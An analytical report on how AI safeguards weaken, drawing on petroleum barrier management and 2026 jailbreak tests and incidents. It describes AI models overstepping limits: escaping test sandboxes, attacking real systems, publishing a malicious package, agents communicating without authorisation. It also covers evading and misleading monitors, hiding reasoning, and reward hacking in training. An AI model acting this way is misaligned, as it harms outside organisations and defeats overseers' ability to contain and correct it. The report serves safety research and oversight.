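The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has a red team that tries to defeat the safeguards of leading models. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the team had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Under these jailbreaks, the systems provided forbidden information almost as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would.

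AISI gauges the strength of a safeguard by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk he gave as leader of the red team, added further comparisons:

| What the testers compared | Expert time needed |
|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes for the earlier one, more than 7 hours for the later one |
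| Recent models from two companies, biological misuse | About 30 minutes and about 5 hours |
| One model, two kinds of request | About 5 hours for biological misuse, about 10 minutes for other harmful requests |

The rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours is progress, and it followed the addition of classifiers and new training methods at several companies. But an unchanged safeguard may weaken as attacks on it become public. The earlier system took 10 minutes because an already public attack worked on it, while the later one required the testers to develop a new attack. If somebody published that new attack and the developer did nothing, the next person might need only minutes.

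Davies calls expert time a rough measure. His team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time the companies improved their defences, so seven hours of expert time may not indicate the same strength from one year to the next. AISI also expects novices to take far longer than its experts.

In spring 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks. AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing for the next version, GPT-5.6, according to OpenAI documentation cited by the security vendor Penligent.

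Hours of human effort may also become a less useful measure of safeguard strength. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### FAR.AI's test of known attacks

AISI's experts look for new attacks, whereas *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study by the nonprofit FAR.AI, tested how well safeguards resist old ones. FAR.AI collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from publications, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. The researchers drew 1,000 of the more than 100 million valid combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer put together another 500.

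The researchers tried the 1,500 attacks on the flagship models of four companies in July 2026. The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, they first tried each attack on 8 requests in an area and then on 24 others, and dropped it if it failed on more than half. They tried the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the area and counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of them.

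Three automated checks assessed whether an answer complied with the request, was relevant and contained the harmful content. People also labelled 600 answers, and the automated verdict matched their labels in 89% of cases. It counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of successful ones, so the study is more likely to have undercounted jailbreaks than overcounted them.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
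|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The lower bound of $14,200 comes from FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). All the costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would spend.

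A model can have weaknesses even if every attack in a test fails. If none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would leave about 300,000 working attacks in a pool of 100 million. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which tend to work best against strong safeguards. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol and an alleged narrower one that led the US government to suspend access to Claude Fable 5.

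The study didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct or would help anyone cause harm. The two weaker models' results are still a serious problem, because other companies had already described and deployed defences against these attacks.

FAR.AI adapted most of the published techniques because it expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of well-known attacks. Hundreds of the adapted versions worked on Grok and Gemini. A developer that blocks one published prompt may therefore pass a repeat of the test without fixing the underlying weakness.

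### Model updates and fine-tuning

A developer that replaces a model cannot assume the new one refuses the same requests. *AI Security Leaderboard* compared Grok 4.5 with the older Grok 4.3. For biological requests, 10 of the expert-built attacks were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. Someone who checked only the biological results would have concluded that the update made the model safer.

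The comparison is not perfectly controlled. FAR.AI tested the two versions two weeks apart and allowed Grok 4.5 longer answers, although it found that the other version's shorter limit had affected very few results. The comparison also can't show whether the difference came from a change in training, a change to the filters or something else.

Upgrading to a more capable model does not necessarily bring stronger safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). It attributes strong safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into them.

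Customers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. AISI warns that this access may create vulnerabilities that are hard to deal with. The problem is worst with open-weight models, which anyone can download, because users can easily remove the trained refusals and switch off any separate classifier. According to the published summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

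### New tasks and outdated classifiers

When AI developers connect a model to new tools or let it work longer without supervision, they often go beyond the assumptions under which they tested a safeguard. An offshore operator would do the same by receiving larger supply vessels than the designers planned for. FAR.AI tested only chat, with no tools, so a good result in its study is weak evidence about a model that can run programs or browse the internet.

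The assumptions behind safeguards can become outdated quickly. In 2023, the most advanced models almost never completed software tasks that would take a person an hour. By mid-2025, the most advanced models succeeded more than 40% of the time, according to AISI. A developer that had tested its safeguards on short tasks in 2023 would have had little evidence about whether they worked on the longer tasks its customers were giving the model two years later.

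A classifier can become outdated in a similar way if the developer replaces the main model but keeps the classifier. The classifier may work as well as it did when it was approved, but its designers assumed a different main model. AISI points out that a more capable model may be easier to attack when a weaker monitoring model cannot understand everything the main model can.

The same problem arises inside AI companies, where models write much of the code and other models monitor them. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI. They note that a new model behaves differently from the old one from the day it is introduced, but the monitor's rules are still based on the old model's behaviour until someone updates them. This mismatch lasts longer if staff start using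 the new model before tests are complete.

### Exemptions and deleted rules

The Oxford and SaferAI researchers also expect safeguards to weaken through decisions that each seem sensible, as exceptions to permissions accumulate and staff remove monitoring rules that have never flagged a real problem.

Deleting a rule that has flagged nothing can be reasonable, because rules take effort to maintain and may cause false alarms. But a rule meant to detect something rare will normally have flagged nothing, just as an emergency shutdown valve may go years without an emergency. The absence of flags alone doesn't show whether the rule is useless or hasn't been needed.

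The researchers also found that the companies' public documents name one role that can approve the temporary use of a model before an audit is complete, but nobody who can withdraw that approval. A company may have assigned this task internally without saying so publicly. If nobody is clearly responsible for it, a temporary exemption could easily become permanent, as happened with NASA's repeated waivers.

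This evidence is weaker than the evidence on jailbreaks. The researchers applied safety methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants to a generic company they constructed from public statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Help Net Security cites no count of exemptions at a real company. The mechanism is plausible because Vaughan and Rasmussen documented similar processes elsewhere, but nobody outside the companies can tell how far it has gone.

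### When each miss does more harm

A safeguard can become inadequate even if it keeps blocking the same share of harmful requests. Suppose a classifier misses one harmful request in 1,000 both this year and next, but the model behind it goes from explaining only basic hacking to being able to break into a company's network. Each miss can then do much more harm. Similarly, a fire pump that still delivers 10,000 litres a minute is no longer sufficient if the operator adds equipment that could feed a larger fire.

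Models' cyber capabilities have grown quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded this trend. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

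Task length does not measure harm, and AISI says its tests do not show how the models would perform against well-defended systems. But a safety case that allows a certain rate of misses relies on an estimate of how much harm each miss can do. If that estimate is a year old, the allowed rate may be too high.

### Models that are harder to test and monitor

At Buncefield, the switch responded correctly in a test and then failed in service. An AI model can also pass a test and then fail in use, but for a different reason. According to the International AI Safety Report (2026), some models can now distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

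Developers therefore also monitor models in use. Often one model reviews another's actions and written reasoning, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains. "Monitorability" is how well people can tell from such evidence what a system is doing. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked it across AISI's tests of unreleased models and concluded that many of the properties it depends on were weakening, some faster than expected.

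*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings from 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning has less to check if the model can solve hard problems without writing anything down.

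In another experiment, AISI told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach. The monitor saw only their actions. In the least protected sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

The 45% covers only the runs in which Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to escape. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions. The experiment measures how well a model can evade one kind of monitor when instructed to, which may be very different from how often it would do so in real use.

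OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, according to Digi24's *AI devine tot mai greu de supravegheat*, a Romanian report that draws on the news site Axios. OpenAI says it did not intend this. It disputes a report by The Information that a new technique for improving performance may have made the reasoning less transparent.

### How this differs from mechanical wear

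A constant failure rate, like the one assumed for the gas detector, is a reasonable approximation for many machines but not for an AI safeguard under attack.

AI safeguards can weaken suddenly, whereas a worn valve may close a little more slowly each year, giving maintenance staff a trend to follow. A safeguard can block every attempted attack until somebody finds a method that works, and then fail whenever an attacker uses it. Updates and new tools also change a safeguard's strength abruptly. A year without a successful attack is therefore little help in predicting whether one will succeed in the next month.

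Attackers choose the input most likely to get through a safeguard, whereas leaks happen independently of whether a detector is working. In FAR.AI's study, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the attacks an expert put together. Unlike the Norwegian failure fractions, neither figure estimates how likely the safeguard is to fail when needed, because that depends on who is attacking.

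Jailbreaks also spread. If 1,000 gas detectors each fail at a rate of 0.02 a year, about 20 will fail that year, at different times and places, whereas a published jailbreak can work for every user of a model on the same day. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that many people who find jailbreaks publish them on the social network X, and cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

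Finally, one attack can defeat several layers. Suppose refusal training and a classifier each miss 5% of attacks. If the misses were independent, only 0.25% of attacks would get past both. But an attacker can search for an input that defeats both and reuse it. Safety engineers would call this a common-cause failure, but they usually estimate how often such failures happen from accidents and equipment records, whereas an attacker can cause one deliberately.

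### Cheap tests and fast repairs

AI developers also have advantages over offshore operators. Testing does not wear out a model, but it can wear out a blowout preventer, and replacing a part on the seabed means lifting equipment through deep water. FAR.AI's software can run thousands of attacks automatically, and a developer could repeat them after every update.

Developers can also test layers separately, which the Deepwater Horizon's crew could not do with the control system's modules. OpenAI gave AISI access to versions of its system with certain safeguards switched off, so that testers could examine the others individually. This should make it easier to notice a failure in one layer that another layer would otherwise hide.

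A developer that runs its model on its own servers can deliver repairs to every user quickly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods can block a whole class of attacks based on a few examples. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, so he knows the process well but has an interest in more testing.

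FAR.AI's results show that sustained work can keep a safeguard strong against known attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, or the newer Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI Security Leaderboard* attributes this to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic introduced in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025.

Fast repairs help less when the developer is slow to learn of an attack. Suppose attackers find a new universal jailbreak every 60 days, and the developer takes three days to learn of each one and block it. Attackers then have a working jailbreak 5% of the time. If the developer takes 30 days, they have one 50% of the time. The time to a repair therefore matters as much as the time between tests, especially when attackers keep a jailbreak secret.

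Reports of jailbreaks do not always reach someone who can act on them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI, now SpaceXAI, a universal jailbreak with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Some companies run bug bounties, but the confidentiality terms may prevent a researcher from warning other companies whose models have the same weakness. These terms also make it hard for outsiders to learn how long repairs take.

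In *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report republished by The Star, Davies says that companies try to fix the problems AISI finds and then report back. But a reported fix still needs checking. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after the six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, but The Decoder reports that a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI blocked the specific attacks AISI had reported, and AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Developers cannot fix open-weight models this way, because users keep the copies they download.

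### Does barrier management work against an attacker?

The Norwegian petroleum industry has begun to address this question for its own computer systems. Section 5 of the Management Regulations does not distinguish between accidents and attacks, so it also applies when someone hacks into a platform's control system. *Cybersecurity Barriers and Performance Requirements* (Øien, Jaatun and Thieme, 2025) proposes a way for companies to comply, and defines a cybersecurity barrier as a measure that detects abnormal conditions, prevents them from developing into a cyberattack or limits the damage.

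They sort security measures using PSA's scheme, replacing the flow of energy with the flow of information. Checking a memory stick for malware before use is part of normal operation, so it belongs to safe design. Software that detects malware and stops it from running is a barrier. Promptly testing and installing updates to that software is a performance-influencing factor.

Their method has nine steps. A company starts with an existing security standard, picks out the requirements that concern barriers, and works out which equipment, people and actions perform each barrier function. It then sets verifiable performance requirements, adapts them to each part of the facility and keeps checking that they are met. When the researchers sorted the requirements in two parts of IEC 62443, an international standard for industrial control systems, they judged that 34 of the 87 in one part and 28 of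 the 51 in the other concerned barriers.

Researchers have found that security standards often require a company to have a measure but not to show how well it works. This distinction is just as important for AI, because a developer can still meet a requirement to have a classifier after the classifier has gotten worse. If the requirement is instead that the classifier block a stated share of a defined set of attacks, a tester can verify whether it does.

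Øien and colleagues illustrate verification with daily backups that should be 90% reliable. Someone checks ten backups from the past two weeks. The status is green if at most one has failed, yellow if two to four have failed, and red if five or more have failed. Yellow and red both mean that the barrier is impaired.

This works for backups, which often fail by accident, but would be misleading for jailbreaks. Suppose one in 1,000 possible attacks defeats a classifier. Ten random tests would then find nothing 99% of the time, and the display would be green. An attacker who tried 3,000 attacks would have about a 95% chance of getting through, and one who read about a working attack online would need only one attempt.

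Much of barrier management still applies despite this problem. Developers can still specify what each safeguard is for, who must act on its alerts and how well it must perform. They can treat a newly discovered jailbreak as an impairment, inform the people who need to know, and restrict access to the most dangerous capabilities as a compensating measure until they repair the safeguard. However, they cannot rely on a constant failure rate or a fixed set of test attacks. Performance requirements have to change when attackers learn something new, much as antivirus software needs regular updates.

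The proposal is largely untested. It builds on work with two companies whose approaches differed greatly, and Øien and colleagues do not report a trial showing that it stops attacks. They acknowledge that a standard may omit a necessary barrier, and that starting from attack scenarios instead would not solve this, because the list of scenarios might also be incomplete. Sorting the measures also requires expert judgement.

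The need for confidentiality also makes it harder to tell staff about impaired AI safeguards. Norwegian rules require personnel to know which barriers are impaired, and a platform operator can tell the whole crew about a faulty fire pump at little risk. But a list of working jailbreaks would help an attacker, so an AI developer has to decide who needs the details and who only needs to know that the safeguard is impaired.

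## What did the AI safeguard failures of 2026 show?

In most of the AI safeguard failures that became public in 2026, the safeguard had either never been in place or was working as designed when a person or a model got past it, rather than having weakened over time. The clearest example of gradual weakening was Anthropic's review of its training environments, which could not keep up with the number of new environments. Developers rarely discovered these failures through their own routine checks.

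### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it for cyber defence. Both run on the same underlying model, so Anthropic relied on safeguards to keep the public from using the model's most dangerous cyber capabilities.

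Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes several layers of safeguards, including refusal training, classifiers and later analysis of how people used the model. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, because a user who gets slightly past the classifiers should still reach only harmless material.

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had bypassed the safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

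On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model without a licence, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and withdrew the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after about 18 days offline.

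Anthropic and the Trump administration disagree about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic says that Fable 5 found some software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same code. But Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that administration officials claimed the bypass opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model.

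Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. Her opinion supports Anthropic, but Anthropic had shown her the report. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its concern. On 18 June, four members of Congress asked the Commerce Department for the technical evaluations behind the order. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), also asked whether the department had judged other models by the same standard.

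Accounts differ on whether Anthropic refused to act. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports both accounts. A source close to the company told Fox Business that it never refused to fix anything. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic.

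There is also an unconfirmed claim of real misuse. Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China of using the same jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

The two sides had not agreed on a performance requirement that could settle the argument. At the launch, Anthropic had said it expected people to find some narrow jailbreaks and aimed to make universal ones very expensive. By that standard, the safeguards were not impaired. The administration evidently applied a stricter standard but did not explain it in the letter to Anthropic. Anthropic and other companies have since proposed a scale of jailbreak severity.

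The suspension was a very broad compensating measure, like shutting down a whole platform because of one disputed test result. It removed any risk from the bypass, but also took the model away from people using it to find and fix vulnerabilities.

To repair the safeguard, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before, and these go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, but FAR.AI's July test provides broader evidence because it found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 after the model's return.

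Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred more narrowly to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Lutnick lists Anthropic's commitments, such as reporting malicious activity, and says the department could reimpose the controls.

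The weakness in the safeguards was probably there from the start. Amazon reported the bypass two days after the release, and nothing suggests that the safeguards weakened in that time, so the case does not show decay.

### Test environments that were not isolated

Developers test how dangerous a model could be by asking it to break into a simulated computer network. The classifiers and monitoring that protect the public version would hide what the model can do, so developers often switch them off and rely mostly on containment for safety.

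On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of these tests had been connected to the real internet. The contractor Irregular had provided the test environments, and because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither knew about the connection. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three models gained access to three organisations' real systems.

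In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran. The package was available for about an hour before the public software repository's automatic security systems, a barrier that belonged to neither Anthropic nor Irregular, removed it.

The earliest of these three incidents took place in April, so it went unnoticed for about three months. OpenAI disclosed a similar incident on 21 July, and Anthropic began reviewing its records two days later. It stopped all cyber evaluations that day, had identified all three incidents by the next day, and contacted the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

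Anthropic emphasises that it found the incidents through a proactive review. In a letter to Amodei, Congressman Greg Casar countered that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught them (Casar, 2026). The speed of the review supports his criticism, because the evidence was already in Anthropic's records and the company needed only two days to find it.

The review also missed an incident. It covered 141,006 test runs, but Anthropic had used an AI agent to select them, and the agent overlooked some runs with internet access. Anthropic found this fourth incident in August, while preparing records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and dated from January, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

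Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no further incidents of similar severity. The first review had the same limitation as a proof test with incomplete coverage.

**Anthropic's change of mind.** In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' behaviour. It took some comfort from the newest of the three models, which stopped its attack after realising that the target was real. Anthropic later reran that model from points in the original record and found that it usually continued the attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

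The assessment also found that Mythos 5 had ignored strong evidence that it was on the real internet. Clearer evidence did not change its actions much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well such simulations predict behaviour on the real internet.

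The models' training was therefore a weaker barrier than Anthropic had assumed in July. Anthropic also checked which other safeguards would have stopped the three incidents:

- Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three.
- The classifiers that check autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two.
- New monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

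Those monitors failed because they accepted Mythos 5's argument that its surroundings were simulated. This is a form of common-cause failure, since the same faulty reasoning misled both the model and the system checking it. The results come from Anthropic's own tests after the event. METR has agreed to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks.

Irregular was also the contractor in cases at Meta and Google. A supplier shared by several developers can be another common cause of failure, because one wrong assumption about its test environments may weaken containment at every developer it works for.

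The UK AI Security Institute reported a further incident on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during the Institute's own tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so no isolation had failed.

### Filters switched off for contractors

Anthropic's longest known safeguard failure of the year involved classifiers meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Anthropic first released models with these classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and give feedback for training. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the failure, citing a risk report that Anthropic published on 14 August.

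A setting intended only for internal use switched off both the blocking and the logging for about eleven months. Without the logs, the usual reviews could not reveal that anything was missing, which made this a latent failure in the strict sense. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

The remaining protection was contractor vetting, which Anthropic left to outside firms. Many of those firms had no screening that could have stopped even the less capable attackers Anthropic plans for.

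Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the conversations. It flagged 1,197 as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red teaming by others. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 from the red teaming, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the risk to the public, but acknowledges that the gap makes it more likely that other problems of this kind remain undiscovered.

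The failure also affected a risk rating that Anthropic had already published. Its February risk report had not considered these platforms, and the rating depended partly on a safeguard that was switched off. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

An outside tip in April 2026 revealed another problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. The access lasted several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it included Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. As with the test environments, Anthropic was slow to find the problem but acted quickly once it knew, containing this one within 90 minutes.

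### The OpenAI incidents

On 18 June, an OpenAI system gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event and at least ten days after finding out. Anthropic, by comparison, took three days to contact the organisations its models had attacked. These dates alone do not show whether a safeguard had degraded, whether the system had defeated it, or whether one existed at all.

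More is known about the intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' cyber capabilities in an isolated environment. The models used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape, then broke into Hugging Face's systems. They had to get past existing containment, whereas Anthropic's models had found an open connection.

The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after that disclosure, according to its technical report on the incident.

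OpenAI could have acted about seven weeks before it traced the attack. As Casar points out, OpenAI acknowledges in its report that an internal team saw the models communicating without authorisation in late May, but nobody escalated the significance of this. In barrier terms, a person detected the abnormal condition, but nobody took the action that should have followed.

ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* notes that OpenAI had already published an independent review by METR when Anthropic was planning one. METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged messages, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Both the boundary around the test and the separation between agents had therefore failed.

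A third incident followed on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside AI service, as the Press Trust of India reported later that month. OpenAI stopped the run. It had made the incident public by 25 September, so it noticed this one within five days.

### Have the pauses ended?

Both companies paused some of their work while they repaired their safeguards. A pause is a strong compensating measure for weak containment, because a model that isn't running cannot escape. But it does not reveal other past incidents or show whether the repair will work.

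Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely depended on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It added a classifier that stops a test if the model tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, and asked its partners to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation. By 31 August, both kinds of evaluation and most of the training had resumed. Some high-risk training environments remained paused pending manual review or an updated classifier.

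OpenAI quarantined the research model at the centre of the Hugging Face incident. It also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run. On 2 September, Casar still described that run as on hold, but OpenAI says it restarted the run on 28 August.

The incident of 20 September came 23 days after the restart. OpenAI's additional safeguards had evidently not closed every route out, but it noticed the problem much sooner than in June. It then announced a much broader pause, covering other training, testing and use of its most capable models with software tools, and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI will resume training only when it is confident it has additional safeguards. As of reports from late September, the pause was still in force and OpenAI had set no end date.

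### Which failures involved decay?

Anthropic's test environments and contractor platforms each lacked a safeguard that people believed was in place. Judging by Anthropic's account, the classifiers had never run on the contractor platforms. The test environments may also have been connected to the internet from the start, but Anthropic does not say when the misconfiguration began. More frequent maintenance would not have helped in either case. Someone needed to check that each safeguard worked before relying on it, and simply trying to reach the internet from inside the test would have revealed the connection.

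In the Hugging Face and 20 September incidents, models defeated existing limits. Amazon's researchers also got past an existing safeguard, though their finding may not count as a failure. In these cases, checking that the safeguard was switched on would have found nothing wrong, and finding the weakness required trying to defeat the safeguard.

Among the 2026 failures, Anthropic's review of its training environments is the closest example of a safeguard decaying over time. These environments are exercises in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, and a faulty exercise may teach the model to cheat. Anthropic used an automated system to check the exercises and had a person decide what to do about any it flagged.

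By spring 2026, according to Anthropic, staff were creating environments faster than the system could vet them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Misconfigurations had also accumulated in the software, and some training runs accidentally used the model's written reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its thinking. The review process had become inadequate because the workload had grown, as it had at Buncefield.

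In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to these environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of them and put them back into use only after repairs. The company noticed this weakness itself and acted before the summer's incidents became known.

This decay may have contributed to those incidents. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. The experiment shows that faulty training can produce such behaviour, but Anthropic found no single root cause for what Mythos 5 did.

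The published cases probably misrepresent how often each kind of failure occurs. An attack on another company is likely to come to light eventually, while a review process that slowly gets worse may never cause a visible incident. Anthropic appears often partly because it has disclosed a lot. According to The Next Web, no competitor has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The number of known cases is therefore a poor way to compare the companies.

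The table shows how long the developer took to notice each failure or learn of it from others. If the date a weakness began is unknown, the time runs from the first known incident.

| Case | Safeguard relied on | Impaired since | Who noticed | Time until noticed | What compensated | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Refusal training, classifiers and monitoring | Probably its release on 9 June; Anthropic disputes that it was impaired | Amazon | 2 to 3 days | Suspension for about 18 days | Defeated, severity disputed |
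| Anthropic's tests, three incidents | Isolation from the internet | April or earlier | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | About 3 months | Nothing at first; then a pause in testing | Apparently never in place |
| Anthropic's tests, fourth incident | Isolation from the internet | January or earlier | Anthropic, while preparing records for METR | About 7 months | Nothing at first; testing had already paused when Anthropic found it | Apparently never in place |
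| Contractor platforms | Biological classifiers | May 2025 | Anthropic | About 11 months | Only the vetting of contractors, which was often weak | Never in place |
| Medicare portal | Unclear | 18 June or earlier | Unclear; OpenAI learned of it in August | About 6 to 10 weeks | Unclear | Unclear |
| Hugging Face | Isolation of the test and of the agents from each other | First warning sign in late May | An OpenAI team saw the sign; Hugging Face disclosed the attack | About 7 weeks from the sign, or 9 days from the start of the attack | Quarantine of the model and pauses in training, which ended in August | Defeated |
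| Training run of 20 September | Network restriction | Unclear | OpenAI | 5 days at most | End of the run and a broad pause, still in force in late September | Defeated |
| Anthropic's training environments | Automated and human review | Spring 2026 or earlier | Anthropic | Unclear | A freeze on changes for about a month | Decayed |

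## How can a developer check that safeguards still work?

A developer can write down what each safeguard must achieve, test it on a schedule and after certain events, and decide in advance what to do if it fails. Tests with known attacks can show that a safeguard has got worse. To learn how well it would work against new attacks, the developer has to keep paying people to look for them.

The five steps in the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* are a useful starting point:

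1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under which assumptions.
2. List the safeguards, including "maintenance safeguards", which keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they are good enough, with third parties either collecting it or assessing it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can weaken a safeguard that was strong enough at release.
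5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify relying on the safeguards.

Barrier management can add detail, especially to the second and fourth steps.

### A register of safeguards

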